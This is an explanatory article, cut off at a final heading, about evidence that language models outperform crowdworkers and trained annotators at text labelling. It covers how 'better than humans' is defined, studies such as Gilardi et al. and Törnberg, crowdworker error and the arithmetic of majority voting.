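# Language models that outperform typical human writers and annotators: the evidence, the causes and what it shows

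## Who is being compared with whom

Large language models, such as those that ChatGPT and Claude run on, are neural networks that produce text. Developers train them mostly on web pages and books, answers that people wrote for the purpose, and people's verdicts on which of two answers is better. The models often score higher than people, though one might expect a system that learns to reproduce what people write to end up only about as good as they are. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform (here Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk), at labelling tweets and news articles for things like relevance, stance and topic. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average across four datasets. By 2023 the best systems had also passed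 the published human score on six of the ten tests in SuperGLUE, a standard suite of language-understanding tasks in English.

The people a language model learned from are usually not the people it outperforms. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that one might assume a model can at best equal a human expert, because its only objective is to match the distribution of human outputs. It helps to identify both groups of people before asking where that assumption fails.

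### What the model learns from people

Training begins with predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. If 70 percent of writers continue a phrase with one word and 30 percent with another, the ideal predictor gives those words probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. It therefore reproduces the whole spread of what people write, including their mistakes.

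So the model is imitating a group. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from this point, which helps explain the model's range. No single person converses equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, but the group that wrote the training text does. The model also has to predict each writer, not the group's average member. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, compares the model to an actress who has to predict every drunk in one particular bar as an individual. The preceding words carry a lot of information about who is writing, and a good predictor uses it.

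Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. A person can spend an hour composing a rap battle, but a perfect predictor would have to anticipate each word on the fly, which is harder than writing it. Several commenters objected that what a training objective rewards in the limit tells you little about what a real network of finite size will reach. Both points seem right. The argument shows that the task doesn't limit models to the human level, but not that any actual model has passed it.

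*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reports that people did worse than the models at guessing the next token of web text, even after an hour or two of practice. With enough practice, some people might beat the smaller models in the comparison. But people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, one of those models. Predicting the next token well requires weighing every plausible continuation, while a writer needs to find only one good one. A model can therefore be far better than people at predicting text, the task it is trained on, and still write worse than they do.

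Two further stages usually follow. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, developers pay people to write good responses to instructions and train the model to imitate them, so the model is still imitating people, but a much smaller group. Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) points out that these writers are mostly not experts, so the model may become more obliging but worse at passing on what only an expert would have written. In preference training, developers train the model to produce what people rate highly rather than what people write. Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) notes that nobody then has to demonstrate the behaviour, so the demonstrators' ability no longer limits the model in any obvious way. Recent models are also trained on problems with checkable answers, such as computer-generated mathematics. Imitation is therefore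 only one possible explanation when a modern chatbot beats a group of people, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave these later stages out of their theory.

### The people in a comparison

A demonstrator is someone whose text, labels or actions the model trains to imitate. A general chatbot's demonstrators are millions of web authors and a much smaller number of paid writers. An annotator assigns labels to items in a study, such as "hostile" to a post or "economy" to an article. Annotators may be crowdworkers or trained coders, whom the researchers have taught the labelling rules. A reference writer produces the human summary, answer or translation that a study compares with the model's. A rater judges which of two outputs is better.

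One person can hold several of these jobs, but in most studies separate people hold them, which strongly affects what a result means. In the MTurk comparison, ChatGPT beat annotators who hadn't taught it to label tweets. Its training text came from a vast population that included journalists, political scientists and people who argue about politics for a living. Cunningham observes that people tend to write about what they know, so a model predicting the likely answer to a question about bugs will sound like an entomologist. ChatGPT could score above a sample of MTurk workers and still score well below the best of the people who wrote the relevant text, so the result doesn't show that it has surpassed the people it learned from.

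Zhang and colleagues train a model on the chess games of players below a fixed rating, then measure the model's own rating on the same scale. The people the model learns from are therefore the same people it has to beat. Such direct comparisons are rare outside games and simulations, because nobody can test the people who wrote the text on the web.

The person who wrote a reference text may have been aiming at something other than what the rater rewards. Cunningham raises this concern about a summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which the raters worked from explicit rubrics, but it is unclear whether the people who wrote the human summaries were asked to satisfy them. Raters can also be wrong. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) warns that crowdworkers without expertise or much time often pick the answer that sounds confident.

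Researchers score annotators against gold labels, the labels that a study treats as correct, and these usually come from people too. If the labels just record what people think, no model can beat the people who define them, but a model can still match the labels better than other people do. Cunningham says this can happen when the model is more consistent than a varied group of humans, or when the labels come from experts and the humans in the comparison are amateurs.

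### Four standards

R(f) is the expected score of f, which can be a person or a model. It is the average number of points f earns per question, taken over questions drawn from the test and over any randomness in f's answers. The k human contributors are f₁ to f_k. "Better than humans" can mean at least the following.

| Standard | Condition | Headline it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean contributor | R(model) > [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] / k | "Model beats the average contributor" |
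| Best contributor | R(model) > max R(fᵢ) | "Model beats every contributor in the sample" |
| Pooled crowd | R(model) > R(pool), where the pool merges all k answers into one, for instance by majority vote | "Model beats the contributors' combined answer" |
| Specialist with adequate time | R(model) > R(s), where s knows the field and has suitable time, tools and pay | "Model beats a specialist at this task" |

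When the contributors are the model's own demonstrators, the best-contributor condition is what Zhang and colleagues call transcendence.

Suppose five contributors score 60, 65, 70, 75 and 95 percent on a test. Their mean is 73. A model that scores 80 beats the mean, and it beats four of the five people. It is also 15 points behind the best of them. A newspaper could truthfully report that the model outperforms the average contributor, or even most contributors. "AI outperforms humans" would leave out the one person whom you'd actually want to hire. (A model that copied the five in equal proportion, errors and all, would score exactly 73, so the extra seven points need an explanation.)

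The mean also depends on whom the researchers recruit. If a sixth contributor scored 60 percent, the mean would drop to about 71, and the model's lead would grow even though the model hadn't changed. The maximum tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include somebody excellent, so "better than the best of five" is a much weaker claim than "better than the best of five thousand".

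Individual scores don't determine how well the pooled crowd would do. Suppose the test consists of yes/no questions. If the five people err independently, their majority vote is right about 88 percent of the time and beats the model, which scores 80. If they all struggle with the same hard questions, so that each person gets right everything the weaker ones do and a little more, the vote is only as accurate as the middle contributor, at 70 percent, and the model wins. The vote falls short of the best individual's 95 percent in both cases, but a different group's vote can beat its best member. Three independent contributors who each score 75 percent would together reach 84. This is why Cunningham, who defines a similar set of grades in terms of squared error, says that the pooled answer and the best human cannot be ranked in general.

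To reach the top grade on Cunningham's scale, "super-strong", a model must beat whichever human does best on each question. With five independent contributors like those above, at least one is right on more than 99.9 percent of questions, so a model that is right on 80 percent falls far short. Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily get a model past the lower grades, by averaging out noise and combining expertise, but that the top grade would take something more.

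### What published human baselines measure

Published comparisons are often vague about which standard they use. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with older contests, in which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov and its quiz system Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Language benchmarks mostly compare models with whoever signed up for the task.

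The leaderboard for Wang and colleagues' *SuperGLUE* (2019) has one row for humans, but the scores in it were produced in different ways. For six of the ten tests, *SuperGLUE* paid crowdworkers $23.75 an hour, trained them, kept those who scored at or above the median in training, and took a majority vote of five. Those scores therefore reflect the pooled answers of a fairly select group. The human score for another test, on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is an average of individual scores. For a reading-comprehension test, the workers earned $3.60 an hour, and Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that the low pay explains part of the machines' large lead there. The people also answered far fewer questions than the systems did, on one test only about 3 percent of the full set.

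Even the "typical person" needs a definition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the system under test. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), researchers more often use people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators. It recommends reporting where a system falls in the whole distribution of human performance. The model at 80 percent would then be "above four in five of these contributors", which is much more informative than "superhuman".

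The specialist standard is expensive to meet. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the system under test, and the best human attempt became the baseline. This comes close to Cunningham's top grade, though with a very small crowd. Worse conditions for the human participants would make the baseline easier to beat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, therefore requires developers to disclose how much time participants had and what resources they could use, and gives full credit only to developers who also describe how they motivated the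 participants.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) illustrates the difference between outperforming one crowdworker and outperforming a crowd. 468 workers from Prolific scored 900 chatbot responses, with about five workers per response, and OpenAI's model o3 scored the same responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the workers' mean score was 0.583, while the average worker's agreement with the mean of the other workers was 0.320. So o3 matched the crowd better than a single worker did, but this comparison could not show that o3 was better than the crowd, because the crowd's mean was the standard. When the researchers examined individual disagreements by hand, they tended to side with o3, which suggests that o3 judged those cases better than the crowd did.

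## Labelling text: models against single crowdworkers

Researchers who study large collections of text usually need people to label some of it first. They write a codebook, the rules for when each label applies, and give it to research assistants or to crowdworkers, who are cheaper but less careful. In the spring of 2023, Gilardi and colleagues gave the same codebook to ChatGPT and found that it outperformed MTurk workers by about 25 percentage points. Later studies have cited, extended and disputed this headline result, which is real but easy to overinterpret.

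### The MTurk experiment

The researchers used 6,183 texts: 2,382 tweets from 2020 and 2021 about content moderation (how online platforms decide what to remove), 1,606 newspaper articles on the same subject, 1,856 tweets by members of the US Congress, and 339 content-moderation tweets from January 2023. Some labels were simple, such as whether a text was relevant to the subject. Others identified one of six topics, or the author's stance on repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation. The longest list had fourteen policy frames, which are the angles from which a text presents an issue.

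Three political science students learned the codebook and labelled the texts independently, and their labels served as the answer key. Two MTurk crowdworkers also labelled each text. All the crowdworkers were in the United States, had approval rates above 90 percent and held "Master" status, which Amazon gives to selected workers. No one could label more than a fifth of the tweets for a task, which limited how much one careless worker could lower the crowd's score.

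For each label, the model, gpt-3.5-turbo, received the workers' instructions and one text in a new session, with no worked examples ("zero-shot"). It labelled every text four times, twice at a sampling temperature of 1 and twice at 0.2. Lower temperatures make a model favour its most probable output more strongly. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price on MTurk.

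Results varied widely around the 25-point average. ChatGPT was more accurate than the workers on most tasks, but not all. On relevance, which has only two possible answers, it scored 83 percent for the Congress tweets, 81 percent for the news articles, 70 percent for the older content-moderation tweets and 59 percent for the 2023 ones. The last figure is poor, because always giving the more common answer would score at least 50 percent.

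Gilardi and colleagues collected the 2023 tweets to check whether the model was relying on memory, since its training data might have included the older texts. The drop to 59 percent is some evidence that it was, but ChatGPT did much better than the workers on the other task with the same new tweets. The researchers blame the instructions, because the model kept mislabelling tweets about the suspension of particular users and the prompt contained no example of such a tweet. If they are right, memory isn't the main problem, and a gap in the instructions can greatly reduce a model's accuracy.

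### Consistency is not correctness

Gilardi and colleagues scored only the texts on which both students agreed, and counted a label as accurate if it matched the students' label. The students agreed about 79 percent of the time on average, so roughly a fifth of the material was excluded. They disagreed on those texts because the codebook was unclear or because one student made a mistake. Excluding them is reasonable, since there is no agreed answer to score against, but it means the 25-point lead applies to texts with a fairly clear answer.

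It also means the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT was more accurate than the students, because both students automatically count as right on every text that remains. If both misread a rule in the same way, a model that applied it properly would be marked wrong.

The second measure was intercoder agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators gave the same label. It was about 56 percent for the MTurk workers, 79 percent for the trained students, 91 percent for ChatGPT at a temperature of 1 and 97 percent at 0.2. The human figures compare two different people, while ChatGPT's compare two runs of one model on one prompt. The closest human equivalent would be to ask the same worker twice. The figures therefore don't rank the annotators by quality. High agreement between runs doesn't show that the labels are accurate, since a program that labelled every tweet "relevant" would give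 the same labels on every run.

Low agreement between two workers limits their average accuracy, because at least one of them is wrong whenever their labels differ. If they agree on 56 percent of texts, their average accuracy can't be higher than 78 percent, even if both are right every time they agree and one is right every time they don't. By the same arithmetic, 97 percent agreement would allow an accuracy of up to 98.5 percent. ChatGPT's scores of 59 to 83 percent on relevance are far below that, so it must have made most of its mistakes there on both runs, and agreement between runs can't rule out such mistakes.

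A worker who mislabels tweets at random makes the count for each topic noisier, but a model that always mislabels one kind of tweet makes the count wrong in the same direction however many tweets it reads, and running the model again won't reveal the problem. Across the tasks, agreement and accuracy were only loosely correlated (0.36, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

ChatGPT was more accurate on tasks where the students agreed more (a correlation of 0.46), but its lead over the crowdworkers tended to be larger where the students agreed less (−0.37). Apparently, the workers' accuracy fell faster than ChatGPT's as the tasks got harder. These correlations are modest and come from a small number of tasks, but later work has found the same pattern.

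### An answer key that no annotator wrote

Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, avoided using human judgements as the answer key by choosing a question with a factual answer. He took tweets that US senators posted in the two months before the 2020 election and asked whether the author was a Democrat or a Republican. He removed retweets, replies, tweets with links and very short tweets, then drew 250 at random from each party. GPT-4 labelled all 500 tweets ten times, five times at each of two temperatures.

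The human baseline was stronger than in the MTurk experiment. In a pilot, unscreened workers had been no more accurate than guessing, so Törnberg admitted only US-based Masters, added control questions with obvious answers and rejected anyone whose work was indistinguishable from chance. Ten workers judged each tweet. Two political scientists who didn't specialise in US politics also labelled all the tweets.

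GPT-4 was more accurate than every individual human, including both political scientists. It was also more accurate than the combined answer of the ten workers, which was better than either expert's. It therefore exceeded three of the four standards above (the mean contributor, the best contributor in the sample and the pooled crowd), but the study did not compare it with a specialist in American politics.

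Party membership is a matter of record, so the experts had no part in setting the correct answers. Törnberg could therefore score them like everyone else, and they could be outscored. The model also couldn't gain points by sharing the habits of whoever wrote the answer key, as it might when the gold labels are someone's reading of a text. Every annotator guessed "Democrat" too often, which lowered their accuracy because the sample was split evenly between the parties. GPT-4 and the experts did this to a similar degree, and the workers did it significantly more.

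Some of the tweets require background knowledge to label. One praised a friend and neighbour who might soon sit on the country's highest court, without naming her. GPT-4 answered "Republican", and when Törnberg asked why, it cited Amy Coney Barrett, whom President Trump had just nominated to the Supreme Court. Seven of the ten workers also labelled the tweet correctly.

One reason to doubt Törnberg's result is that GPT-4 may have recalled who wrote the tweets. It learned from a large share of the public internet, and senators' tweets from 2020 are public, widely quoted and often printed next to the senator's name. Gilardi and colleagues tested for something like this with their 2023 tweets, but Törnberg used no tweets from after the model's training. GPT-4 wouldn't need to recall a tweet word for word, because recognising a senator's favourite slogan would be enough. Whether that counts as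 cheating is debatable, since a well-informed person would do the same.

The task is also unusual because annotators normally report what a text says, according to a codebook, but here they guess a fact about its author. Some tweets, such as a senator's lament for a dead friend, contain almost no clues to the author's party. American news reports routinely give a politician's party beside the name, so predicting the next word of such reports is close to practising this task. Törnberg's result is strong evidence that GPT-4 could connect political language with parties better than these people could, but weaker evidence that it would be better at applying, say, a new definition of populism.

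A follow-up, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024), used politicians' messages from 11 countries, and GPT-4 again outperformed the experts. This makes it less likely that the earlier result is specific to American politics. GPT-4 also outperformed conventional classifiers, smaller models that learn a single task from labelled examples.

### Where the lead holds and where it shrinks

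Both 2023 experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their exact numbers are mainly of historical interest. The ranking of models above single crowdworkers has held up better. Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues enlarged the Zurich group's four datasets to nearly 10,000 texts and added models that anyone can download in *Open-source LLMs for text annotation* (2024). Such models had already outperformed MTurk workers in an earlier comparison by the same group, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023).

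*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats the labelling behind 14 published papers and includes the most recent crowd comparison. The 165 American crowdworkers agreed with the human coders less than the models did, on both high- and low-reliability tasks. Each worker labelled only 20 texts, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least, so the sample per task is small.

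The same survey describes an experiment by He and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 first explain why some example labels were correct and then label new texts using those explanations. The model beat crowdworkers on one of three yes-or-no tasks and matched them on the other two.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely where models' advantage appears and disappears. Annotators decided whether each sentence of a TED talk expresses an evaluation and, if so, of what kind. "Affect" covers the speaker's feelings, "Judgement" the behaviour or character of people, and "Appreciation" the qualities of things. These categories can be hard to tell apart. When a speaker remarked that it had been "a weird 100 years", one annotator chose Judgement and another Appreciation.

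The human annotators were 24 linguistics undergraduates, not crowdworkers. They had practised for a semester, but none was a native speaker of English, and they did not get to discuss and revise their labels. The gold labels came from one senior researcher, who labelled 440 sentences. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

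| Agreement with the senior researcher | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The rows aren't quite comparable, because the students' figures measure agreement among two students and the researcher, and so include disagreements between the students, while the models' figures involve only the model and the researcher. As a rough correction, treating the three-way figure as an average of its three pairs puts the students' agreement with the researcher at about 0.26 for the yes-or-no question, 0.26 for Affect, 0.15 for Judgement and 0.28 for Appreciation. The models still agree with the researcher more than the students do on all four, though some of the gaps are very small.

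The models and the students are nearly level at judging whether a sentence is evaluative, but the models are better at identifying the kind of evaluation, most clearly for Affect. The pattern is similar in the MTurk experiment, where the lead tended to grow as the trained coders agreed less, and He and colleagues found two ties among their yes-or-no tasks. A likely reason is that ordinary annotators rarely get a simple decision wrong, while a long list of subtle categories requires them to keep the whole codebook in mind for hours. But the evidence for this is thin, and party guessing is an exception, because the model won even though there were only two answers, since choosing between them took knowledge.

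A model can also outperform human annotators and still label text poorly. The best agreement in the table is 0.47. Qwen picked the right kind of evaluation 61 percent of the time, and the three models found only 16 to 22 percent of the sentences that the researcher had marked as Judgement, often labelling them Affect instead. Qwen's F1 score, which combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 out of 1 across three wordings of the prompt. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that neither the students' labels nor the models' were reliable enough to train a classifier on. Because the answer key was a single researcher's reading, it's also hard to know how much of the shortfall is error and how much is reasonable disagreement.

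### Hate speech in Bangla

All the comparisons so far used texts entirely or mostly in English, or concerned politicians whom the web covers heavily. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. The label set had five labels for kinds of hateful content, including "offensive", "harmful" and "violence", and one for everything else. Three graduate students voted on the correct label. Nearly all the models had F1 scores below 0.5, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which had beaten the MTurk workers in English, scored below 0.3.

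None of the 17 models qualified as "human-like" on the study's scale, but the standard was demanding for a subject on which people often disagree. To get full marks for classification, a model had to reach 85 percent on both F1 and Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement. Llama 3.3 had an F1 of only about 0.44, but its kappa was about 0.75, which is substantial agreement. Such a gap can arise when a model handles common labels well and rare ones badly, and half of the comments weren't hateful. Scores rose when Hasan and colleagues cut the labels from six to two, and dropping "offensive" helped most, so much of the difficulty came from overlapping labels.

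The study also had no crowdworkers do the same job for comparison. These models, the newest from around the start of 2025, often disagreed with the students' labels, but a single Bangla-speaking crowdworker might have done no better. The study therefore leaves open whether models outperform single crowdworkers in Bangla, as they do in English.

Hasan and colleagues show that a model can label text consistently but inaccurately. They told each model to label comments as an annotator with a given identity, then negated the identity and counted how many labels changed. Mistral 7B changed fewer than 1 percent of its labels when "female" became "not female", yet its F1 was only 0.24. Gpt-3.5-turbo changed 31 percent of its labels when "journalist" became "not journalist". Gilardi and colleagues measured 97 percent agreement for the same model family, but they repeated one prompt word for word,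 so their test couldn't have revealed this kind of instability.

The models' explanations weren't a dependable guide either. Many of gpt-3.5-turbo's labels were wrong, yet its explanations scored as very similar to the students' on an automatic measure. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that this measure tends to give high scores to almost everything, but the result is still a reason not to rely on explanations like the one GPT-4 gave for the Supreme Court tweet.

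### Which humans, and which machines

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier work in which human annotators still outperformed models on sarcasm, ambiguity and subtle context. This result and the finding that models' lead over crowdworkers grows on harder tasks can both be true, because they may concern different kinds of annotators. A model may be less accurate on a sarcastic post, but the accuracy of a hurried crowdworker who is paid by the item and unfamiliar with the topic may fall further. Someone who knows the community where the post appeared may have no trouble with it.

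A chatbot is not necessarily the best automated tool for labelling text. *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (2023) compared ChatGPT and several open models with conventional classifiers on yes-or-no questions about tweets from US news media. The chatbots' performance varied widely from task to task, and the classifiers consistently beat them, whereas Törnberg found the opposite for party affiliation. The journal version, by Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), softened the title to a question with the answer "Sometimes". The classifiers had an advantage over zero-shot chatbots and new crowdworkers because they had learned from examples that people had already labelled for the same task.

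## Why single crowdworkers make many errors, and what pooling them changes

The two MTurk workers who labelled each text in Gilardi and colleagues' experiment often disagreed. Researchers who build datasets expect this and usually combine several workers' labels. How much that helps depends on why the workers err. They may be inattentive, misread the instructions or know too little about the subject, or the item may have no clear answer.

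### Where the errors come from

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, hired 415 MTurk workers to label pieces of sentences from biomedical abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. (This is not the He and colleagues team that tested GPT-3.5 with explanations.) Most of the workers labeled only 20 to 30 percent of the pieces correctly, when choosing among the five labels at random would get 20 percent right. Many of them had probably stopped trying, since they had all watched a tutorial and passed a qualifying task.

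Attention checks can help separate carelessness from confusion, which accuracy alone can't do. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight German speakers through Prolific to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and mixed in items that told the reader which answers to select. They removed one recruit who failed one of three such checks. Another passed the checks but barely agreed with anyone on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13). That person was evidently reading the comments but applying a different rule. The platform matters too. Peer and colleagues, cited by Xu and Malkin (2026) in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found more serious data-quality problems on MTurk than on Prolific.

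A whole group of workers can misunderstand instructions. In a pilot for the TikTok study, ten workers judged whether comments were anti-immigrant, and their agreement was very low (a kappa of 0.175). They had the written guidelines, but they disagreed about where criticism of immigration policy became an attack on immigrants. Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed the people concerned negatively. Average kappa in the later rounds was between 0.44 and 0.49. The workers in those rounds were new and had passed a screening test, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement.

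Lack of medical knowledge seems to explain only a small part of the crowdworkers' errors on the biomedical abstracts. A doctoral student in informatics, who knew the labelling rules well but had no medical training, agreed with the biomedical expert's gold labels 85.9 percent of the time. Lack of medical knowledge therefore lowered this careful annotator's score by at most 14 points, while most of the crowdworkers scored at least 70 points below a perfect score. Knowledge probably matters more on tasks like guessing a senator's party.

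Some disagreement would remain even if everyone were careful and well informed. One TikTok comment read, in translation, "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a right-wing German party). All six workers agreed that it referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively. He and colleagues examined 200 cases in which their best pooled crowd disagreed with the gold label, and judged that in 32.5 percent the text fitted two labels. Another 13.5 percent made sense only in context, and 41 percent had no clear cause or one outside their categories. When GPT-4 disagreed with the gold label, the text fitted two labels in 41 percent of cases. A single author sorted the cases, so the percentages are rough, but many of the answers counted as errors in both comparisons were close calls.

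### Pay and time

Most crowdwork pays by the task, so workers who take more time over each one earn less per hour. He and colleagues paid about 30 cents per abstract on average. A worker who took 96 seconds, as their biomedical expert typically did, would earn about $11 an hour. One who clicked through in 30 seconds would earn $36 an hour, and one who spent four careful minutes would earn $4.50. The researchers approved all submitted work and then barred the worst workers from later batches, so careless workers could lose future tasks but were still paid for the current one.

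The TikTok workers received £9 an hour, but the budget for the main round was based on each worker spending three hours on about 1,100 comments. That is just under ten seconds to read a comment and answer two questions about it.

A study thus measures how accurately people worked at a particular rate of pay and pace. They could probably do better with more time and a reason to use it, so a model that outperforms them in the study isn't necessarily more accurate than they could be. Neither study varied the pay, so we can't tell from them how large this effect is.

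### Workers who use language models

A worker who earns a fixed sum per task also has a reason to let a chatbot do it. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers a dollar to summarise a medical abstract, which they expected to take about four minutes (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries that workers had written before ChatGPT existed from ChatGPT's own. It marked between 33 and 46 percent of the 46 new summaries as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold. The researchers also logged keystrokes and found that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier marked all five as human-written.

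*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, a follow-up on Prolific a month later, put the share at about a third when the instructions didn't mention models. Asking workers not to use models and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying reduced the estimate from about 28 to 16 percent.

Newer estimates differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and found signs of model use in under 10 percent of responses on Prolific and over 80 percent on MTurk. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used a model. Researchers may also miss much of this use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 reported seeing model-written responses, but the share was 60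 percent among those with more than five years' experience.

All these figures are for writing tasks. Labelling a short text takes a few seconds, and He and colleagues thought their workers would take longer to copy each text into a chatbot than to label it themselves. If workers do use models for labelling, the human baseline includes some model answers, which would normally narrow the gap between human and model scores. So this kind of cheating is a poor explanation for a model's lead over a crowd.

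Workers' use of language models is more damaging when researchers pool the workers or use their labels as an answer key, because workers who consult the same model share its mistakes. In the 2023 follow-up, summaries that the classifier marked as synthetic kept more of the abstract's essential keywords (40 percent, against 31 percent for the others), but they were also much more alike. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) openly showed model suggestions to some of its 410 annotators and found a similar effect. Those annotators' labels shifted towards the model's, and the model scored much higher when their labels served as the answer key.

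### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each worker is right with probability p, and that one worker's errors tell you nothing about another's. A vote among three workers is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.7 this comes to 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number of workers n, the majority is right with probability

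P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k workers out of n. If p is above one half, P(n) approaches 1 as the crowd grows. If p is below one half, it approaches 0, because a bigger crowd is then more certain to choose the wrong answer.

Now let the workers share some difficulties. They are each right with probability 0.8 on four fifths of the items and 0.3 on the rest, perhaps because the remaining items invite a particular misreading. Their average is still 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, but voting helps them much less:

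| Workers voting | Accuracy if each is right 70% of the time on every item | Accuracy if each is right 80% of the time on four fifths of items and 30% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

A very large crowd with these shared difficulties gets nearly all the easy items right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so its accuracy settles at 80 percent. (Medium-sized crowds do very slightly better, peaking at about 80.7 percent with thirteen workers, because they still get a few hard items right by luck.)

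Voting works well against errors caused by inattention, because careless workers tend to err on different items. It does little when most workers misread the same instruction, don't know the same fact, or consult the same chatbot. You can't tell from the workers' average accuracy whether their errors are shared or independent.

### GPT-4 against a well-run crowd

He and colleagues objected that earlier comparisons had mostly evaluated workers individually, though nobody building a serious dataset would rely on single labels. They also thought MTurk's "Master" status, which both Gilardi and colleagues and Törnberg had used to select workers, was a poor guide to quality. In their own experiment, they tried to test the crowd more fairly.

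The 200 abstracts came from papers published in 2022 or later, after GPT-4's training data was supposed to end, and contained 3,177 pieces to label. Twenty workers labelled each piece on a basic web page, and another twenty labelled it on a more polished page with a time lock to deter hasty clicking. After every 50 abstracts, the researchers checked the labels of the most suspicious workers and barred those who were doing badly. The biomedical expert who supplied the gold labels had helped to write the labelling rules.

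| Annotator | Agreement with the gold labels |
|---|---|
| Most single workers | 20–30% |
| Plain vote of 20, polished page | 44.2% |
| Plain vote of 20, basic page | 47.7% |
| Best pooled crowd | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| Informatics doctoral student | 85.9% |
| Best combination of crowd and GPT-4 | 87.5% |

A plain vote can be more accurate than individual workers who are usually wrong, because there are five labels and the correct one only needs more votes than any other. But it gives workers who click at random the same weight as workers who read carefully.

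The best pooled crowd result came from one-coin Dawid–Skene, a method that estimates how reliable each worker is without an answer key. It starts from a provisional consensus and scores each worker by how often they agree with it. It then recomputes the consensus, giving more weight to workers with higher scores, and repeats the two steps until the labels stop changing. If mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels, a worker who is right 20 percent of the time gets no weight, and one who is right 80 percent of the time narrowly outweighs five who are each right 30 percent of the time and agree on a different label.

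GPT-4 beat this crowd by only two points, compared with more than 50 for the typical single worker. But the crowd's 81.5 percent was the highest of 48 results, from eight pooling methods, two web pages and three ways of treating the barred workers' labels, and the researchers needed the gold labels to identify it. A team without gold labels could easily have chosen a much worse combination. The same pooling method on the same web page scored only 51.7 percent when the researchers kept the labels of everyone they later barred. The crowd also cost $4,508, including the qualifying tasks, against $122 for GPT-4.

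The best version of the crowd still found more of the pieces that reported findings than GPT-4 did, 85 percent compared with 78 percent. When the researchers added GPT-4 as one more worker, accuracy rose to 87.5 percent, but only with two of the eight pooling methods and only on the polished page. With the other methods, the combined labels were worse than GPT-4's alone.

On this task, GPT-4 outperformed the average contributor by a huge margin and the pooled crowd by a small one, but it did not outperform a careful doctoral student. This result covers one task and one old model, and GPT-4's labels were also pooled, by majority vote over five runs.

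### The best worker on each item

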